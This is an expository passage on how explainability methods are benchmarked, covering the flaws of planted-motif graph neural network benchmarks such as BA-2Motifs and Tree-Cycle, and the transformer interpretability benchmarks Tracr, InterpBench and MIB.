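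### Motifs that decide the label

The best-documented failures involve graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, so after three layers its vector can hold information from nodes up to three edges away. A node's degree is the number of edges it has.

An explainer gives each node or edge a score for its importance to a prediction. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, describe the usual test:

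1. Generate or choose graphs in which a known pattern, the motif, decides the label.
2. Train a network until it is highly accurate.
3. Run the explainer on the trained network.
4. Compare the explainer's scores with the motif.

Tree-Cycle and BA-2Motifs are two early benchmarks. Tree-Cycle attaches rings of six nodes to a binary tree, and the network must identify which nodes belong to a ring. BA-2Motifs has 1,000 random graphs. Half contain a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) and half contain a ring of five nodes, and the network must identify which motif each graph contains.

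The fourth step assumes that the network uses the whole motif and nothing else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer challenged this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified.

### Four pitfalls

With two classes, a network needs to detect only one motif. It can give the other answer by default through a bias term, which is a constant that doesn't depend on the input. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found an example using a graph network they designed to be converted into small, readable decision trees. On BA-2Motifs, the network answered "house" if at least five nodes looked like part of a house, and "ring" otherwise. It never checked for a ring, so an explainer that highlights the ring is wrong about this network, even though the benchmark scores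 it as fully correct.

Redundant evidence causes a different problem. In Tree-Cycle, almost every node of degree 2 is in a ring, because most nodes in a binary tree have degree 1 or 3. Müller and colleagues' network therefore identified ring nodes by their degree-2 neighbours. It did this in the second layer, where a node has no information from the opposite side of its ring, three edges away. The benchmark's correct explanation still includes all six nodes.

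Redundancy also undermines the common alternative of deleting part of the graph to see whether the prediction changes. If either of two motifs is enough for a label and a graph contains both, deleting one has no effect, even though the network uses it. The damaged graph may also be unlike anything in the training data.

A third pitfall is that a trivial method can find the motif. When the node being explained is in a ring, the other ring nodes are mostly its nearest neighbours, so a method that always highlights nearby nodes will score well without examining the network.

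Finally, the network may be unsuitable for the test. If it misclassifies many graphs, the network may be the reason an explainer fails to find the motif. Even an accurate network can have an architecture that doesn't suit the planted explanation. For instance, if each node averages its neighbours' vectors, every neighbour outside the motif dilutes the average. These neighbours then affect the prediction, so an explainer is correct to report them.

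The assumed answer can also be wrong for real data. Several studies of explainers treat a nitro group, NO₂, as the reason that a molecule in the MUTAG dataset causes mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG has such a group, so its presence can't distinguish the classes. Counting node degrees classifies 89% of the molecules correctly. The confusion arose partly because some researchers had used a different dataset, Mutagenicity, and called it MUTAG.

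### The average degree gives the answer

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a rival solution that avoids motifs altogether. In BA-2Motifs, every graph has 25 nodes, and a house has one more edge than a ring. Graphs with a ring have 25 edges and graphs with a house have 26. Each edge adds 1 to the degree of two nodes, so the average degrees are:

- ring: 2 × 25 ÷ 25 = 2
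- house: 2 × 26 ÷ 25 = 2.08

Any threshold between 2 and 2.08 classifies every graph correctly. Two of the other three benchmarks that Fontanesi and colleagues tested had the same flaw. In BA2grid, the label depends on whether a graph contains a three-by-three grid, and in GridHouse, it depends on whether the graph contains both a grid and a house. Only HouseColors, where the label depends on the colour of a house, had no such threshold.

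The researchers trained three kinds of network, all of which reached 100% accuracy on all four benchmarks. Two of them, GIN and GC, learn how to combine information from neighbours. The third, an echo state network, leaves those weights at carefully chosen random values. The researchers then scored the explainers against two possible answers: the planted motif and the nodes of high degree, which raise the average. A score of 1 means that the explainer ranked every relevant node above every other node, and 0.5 is chance.

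| Benchmark | Network | Explainer | Score for the motif | Score for high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| BA-2Motifs | Echo state | Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| BA2grid | GC | CAM | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| BA2grid | Echo state | CAM | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GridHouse | Echo state | CAM | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Integrated gradients estimates each input's contribution compared with a blank input. CAM measures each node's contribution to the score for the class. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the echo state network used average degree and the other two used the motifs. If so, the original benchmark gave explainers lower scores for correct explanations.

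The evidence is less conclusive than the table suggests. On GridHouse, integrated gradients also scored 1 for high-degree nodes in GIN and GC, the networks that supposedly used motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues think this explainer favours well-connected nodes when the input features carry no information, which would also raise its scores for the echo state network. The CAM results are less affected, but the argument still uses explainers to find out what the networks do, even though the benchmark was meant to test the explainers.

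An input on which the two rules give different answers would provide independent evidence of which one the network uses. For example, adding one edge to the random part of a graph with a ring raises the graph's average degree to 2.08 without attaching a house. A network that uses average degree should then change its answer to "house".

### Repaired benchmarks

Faber and colleagues still preferred planted answers to deleting parts of the graph, and designed three new datasets to avoid the pitfalls. In Infection, some nodes of a directed graph are infected, and the network must give the length of the shortest path from an infected node to each node. If there is only one shortest path, removing any edge from it changes the answer, so none of the evidence is redundant. An explanation that highlighted all the nearby nodes would include many that are not on the path.

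The Negative Evidence graph has 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 white ones. The network must predict whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. If the answer is "red", the blue neighbours are evidence against it, so a good explainer must identify the evidence both for and against the answer. The third dataset concerns communities, groups of nodes with many links between them.

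Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a generator, ShapeGGen, that lets researchers vary the graphs. It works as follows:

1. Start many small graphs from a motif, such as a house, and add nodes that tend to attach to well-connected ones.
2. Link the small graphs so that each node is next to at least one motif and at most K.
3. Label each node with the number of motifs next to it, minus 1.
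4. Give each node some features that correlate with its label and others that are random.
5. Record which nodes, edges and features should appear in an explanation.

In the standard version, K is 2 and the graph has more than 10,000 nodes. When there are several valid explanations, the scoring compares the explainer's output with each one and keeps the best match. This helps only when the designer knows all the valid explanations.

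ShapeGGen's rules don't ensure that it avoids redundant evidence, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it does. A motif counts as next to a node if any one of the motif's nodes is a neighbour, so a network may need to recognise only that neighbour. With K = 2, the network can also predict "one motif" by default and detect only signs of a second. It can also use the features that correlate with the label. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the expected explanation includes every motif within the network's range, which is three edges in the standard version, although only motifs one edge away affect the label.

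The newest of these repairs, by Fontanesi and colleagues (2025), looks for motifs in real molecules. It first colours each atom by its element, then repeatedly recolours it based on its neighbours' colours. Two atoms get the same final colour only if an ordinary graph network cannot distinguish their surroundings. The method then selects molecules for which the presence of one colour separates the classes, and treats the surroundings that colour represents as the correct explanation. The researchers made 15 benchmarks this way, with code to generate over 2,000 more.

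This guarantees that a network can learn the motif, which some hand-made benchmarks don't guarantee. But a network can still learn a different feature that separates the selected molecules equally well, such as their average degree.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) criticised the field for relying on the original benchmarks, a few synthetic datasets they considered inadequate. Chaszczewicz reports that in the group's tests on these datasets, simple baselines such as PageRank, which scores nodes by their place in the network of links, almost always beat the more sophisticated methods. High scores on these datasets were therefore little evidence that a method explained anything.

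The repaired benchmarks haven't produced a stable ranking either:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faber and colleagues | Three new synthetic datasets | Gradient methods had mixed results, two graph-specific explainers did badly |
| Agarwal and colleagues | ShapeGGen | SubgraphX did best on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Three molecular datasets | Gradient methods did best |
| Amara and colleagues | Ten real datasets | The simplest gradient method did best overall |

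SubgraphX searches for the part of a graph that matters most to the prediction. On ShapeGGen, its explanations were about two and a half times as accurate as those of the other methods. But no method did well on every measure, and for node-feature explanations, the best method was only 0.001 more faithful than random choice.

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested ten explainers on eight architectures and six datasets. Chaszczewicz notes that the best method varied by dataset, and that some methods worked only for certain architectures. We would expect this if different architectures learn different solutions, as Fontanesi and colleagues found. However, these studies also differ in their measures and choice of methods, so flawed planted answers can't explain all the disagreement.

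### Writing the mechanism into the weights

A planted answer is safer if it describes the network rather than the data. Lindner and colleagues made this possible for transformers in 2023 with Tracr, a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a language whose operations correspond to what attention and multi-layer perceptrons can do. Tracr computes the weights without training.

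One of its programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. A perceptron first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then attends equally to every position so far and averages the marks. For "x a a a", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the answer at the last position is 1/4.

Since the program specifies what each part does, researchers can compare an interpretability method's output with the true mechanism. But compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that these models have no superposition. A method could find the mechanism just by picking out the nonzero parts. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

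### Training each part for its role

Gupta and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to train new transformers to carry out compiled programs in a prescribed way. They started from interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. In this method, the designer assigns each step of the program to a part of the network and trains the network to respond to interchange interventions as the program does.

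The original method never intervenes on parts without a role, so they can still affect the answer. Suppose a network has three parts, and the first is meant to compute 3x + 2. It might do so correctly while the second part adds x and the third subtracts it. The second and third parts cancel, so the network's answer is always right, and interventions on the first part work as intended. But when the input is 1, replacing the second part's activation with its activation for an input of 5 changes the answer from 5 to 9.

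Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this. Each step of training uses two inputs, a base and a source. For the program that counts x's, let the base be "x a a a" and the source "a x x a", and consider the answer at the last position:

1. Run the program on the base, but replace its marks with those from the source: 0, 1, 1, 0. The program's answer is now 1/2. Make the same replacement in the network, at the perceptron assigned to the marks, and adjust the weights to bring its answer closer to 1/2.
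2. Choose a part that has no role, such as a spare attention head. Run the network on the base with that head's activation from the source. The correct answer is still 1/4, so adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to 1/4.
3. Run the network on the base without any intervention, and again adjust the weights to bring its answer closer to 1/4.

The second item, which is new, discourages spare parts from carrying any information about the input that affects the answer. Training continued until the network passed every intervention of both kinds on a validation set, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

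The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 transformers, 85 of which carry out compiled programs. The other completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". It follows a simplified version of the circuit, or set of connected parts, that Wang and colleagues proposed for this task in GPT-2.

### Do the spare parts really do nothing?

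Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program networks and the sentence network in detail. With the original training method, parts outside the intended circuit often had large effects on the answer. With the strict method, interchange interventions on these parts almost never changed the answer. In the worst case, intervening on one part changed 9% of a network's answers.

Replacing activations with zeros gave a different result. In one network, at least half of the parts outside the circuit then changed 75% or more of the answers. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider this test unreliable.

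The conflict probably arises because strict training penalises a spare part only if its effect varies with the input. The part can still contribute a constant that later parts depend on, and setting it to zero removes that constant. Replacing the activations of parts outside the circuit with their averages, which preserves the constant, had almost no effect, which supports this explanation. The training therefore ensures that spare parts contribute almost no information about the input, but only for inputs like those in training. It does not ensure that a network would work without them.

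### What InterpBench found about circuit discovery

A circuit-discovery method tries to find which parts of a network, and which connections between them, carry out a task. Gupta and colleagues compared five:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, intervenes on each connection, and removes it if the intervention has little effect.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once.
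- A variant with integrated gradients smooths those estimates.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off without changing the answers.
- Another version of subnetwork probing does the same for connections.

ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing for connections was nearly as good, and ordinary attribution patching did badly.

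An earlier comparison, on a few tasks with circuits that researchers had mostly found by hand, could not establish whether ACDC or ordinary subnetwork probing was better. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. But on one network, every method except ordinary attribution patching outperformed ACDC.

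A circuit found by hand is a weaker standard for such comparisons. When Gupta and colleagues intervened on GPT-2, some parts outside Wang and colleagues' circuit had larger effects than some parts inside it. Intervening on the first layer's perceptron changed nearly every answer, yet the circuit that earlier evaluations treated as correct didn't include that perceptron.

The InterpBench ranking may partly reflect how its networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every intervention. They suggest the small gradients as a reason why ordinary attribution patching and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, did poorly. These methods might rank higher on networks with larger gradients.

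### Does a forced mechanism resemble a learned one?

A network forced to implement a mechanism during training may differ from one that learned it on its own. To address this objection, Gupta and colleagues compared network weights, using the program that counts x's as an example. The weights in the forced network's first perceptron were distributed similarly to those of an ordinarily trained transformer, while most of the compiled transformer's weights were zero.

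InterpBench also used ACDC to remove parts from its own networks, compiled networks and ordinary networks, and measured how accuracy changed as more parts were removed. The InterpBench networks' accuracy followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' did.

Both comparisons show an improvement over Tracr, but neither tests whether the networks organise their computations alike, since networks with similar weight distributions can use different algorithms. The less strict training method matched the ordinary networks slightly better in the second comparison, perhaps because it doesn't constrain the network's spare parts. That suggests some tension between making a network realistic and making sure of its mechanism.

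Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each has only one task. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit even here won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This makes InterpBench useful for exposing bad methods, but a good score doesn't show that a method will work on a large model. The small gradients also make failure weaker evidence against a method, since it could fail because of them and still work on a network without them.

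### Testing methods on ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues took the opposite approach in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025), which mainly uses existing language models whose mechanisms nobody planted. One part tests circuit discovery methods, which do well if the few connections they select account for the model's behaviour.

The other part tests whether methods can find a causal variable, an intermediate result that the researchers think the model computes. For example, when the model adds 27 and 35, the variable might be the 1 that people carry from the units to the tens. The method must identify where the model represents this value, and the researchers check that location with interchange interventions between sums.

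For circuit discovery, attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best, which broadly agrees with InterpBench's results. For causal variables, distributed alignment search did best. It trains on interventions to find the directions in a model's activations that represent a chosen variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of many mostly inactive features, did no better than the model's own neurons.

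A low score on MIB may mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the variable. For example, a network that adds with Fourier transforms, like the one described at the start, has no carried 1 to find. In InterpBench, the designer knows the variable is there because the model was trained to contain it, but this raises the question of whether the model is realistic, which MIB avoids.

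Distributed alignment search trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark uses to score it, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without a target variable. Its lead shows that supervision helps locate a variable the researcher has already proposed, but the method doesn't help a researcher who hasn't yet thought of the variable the model uses.
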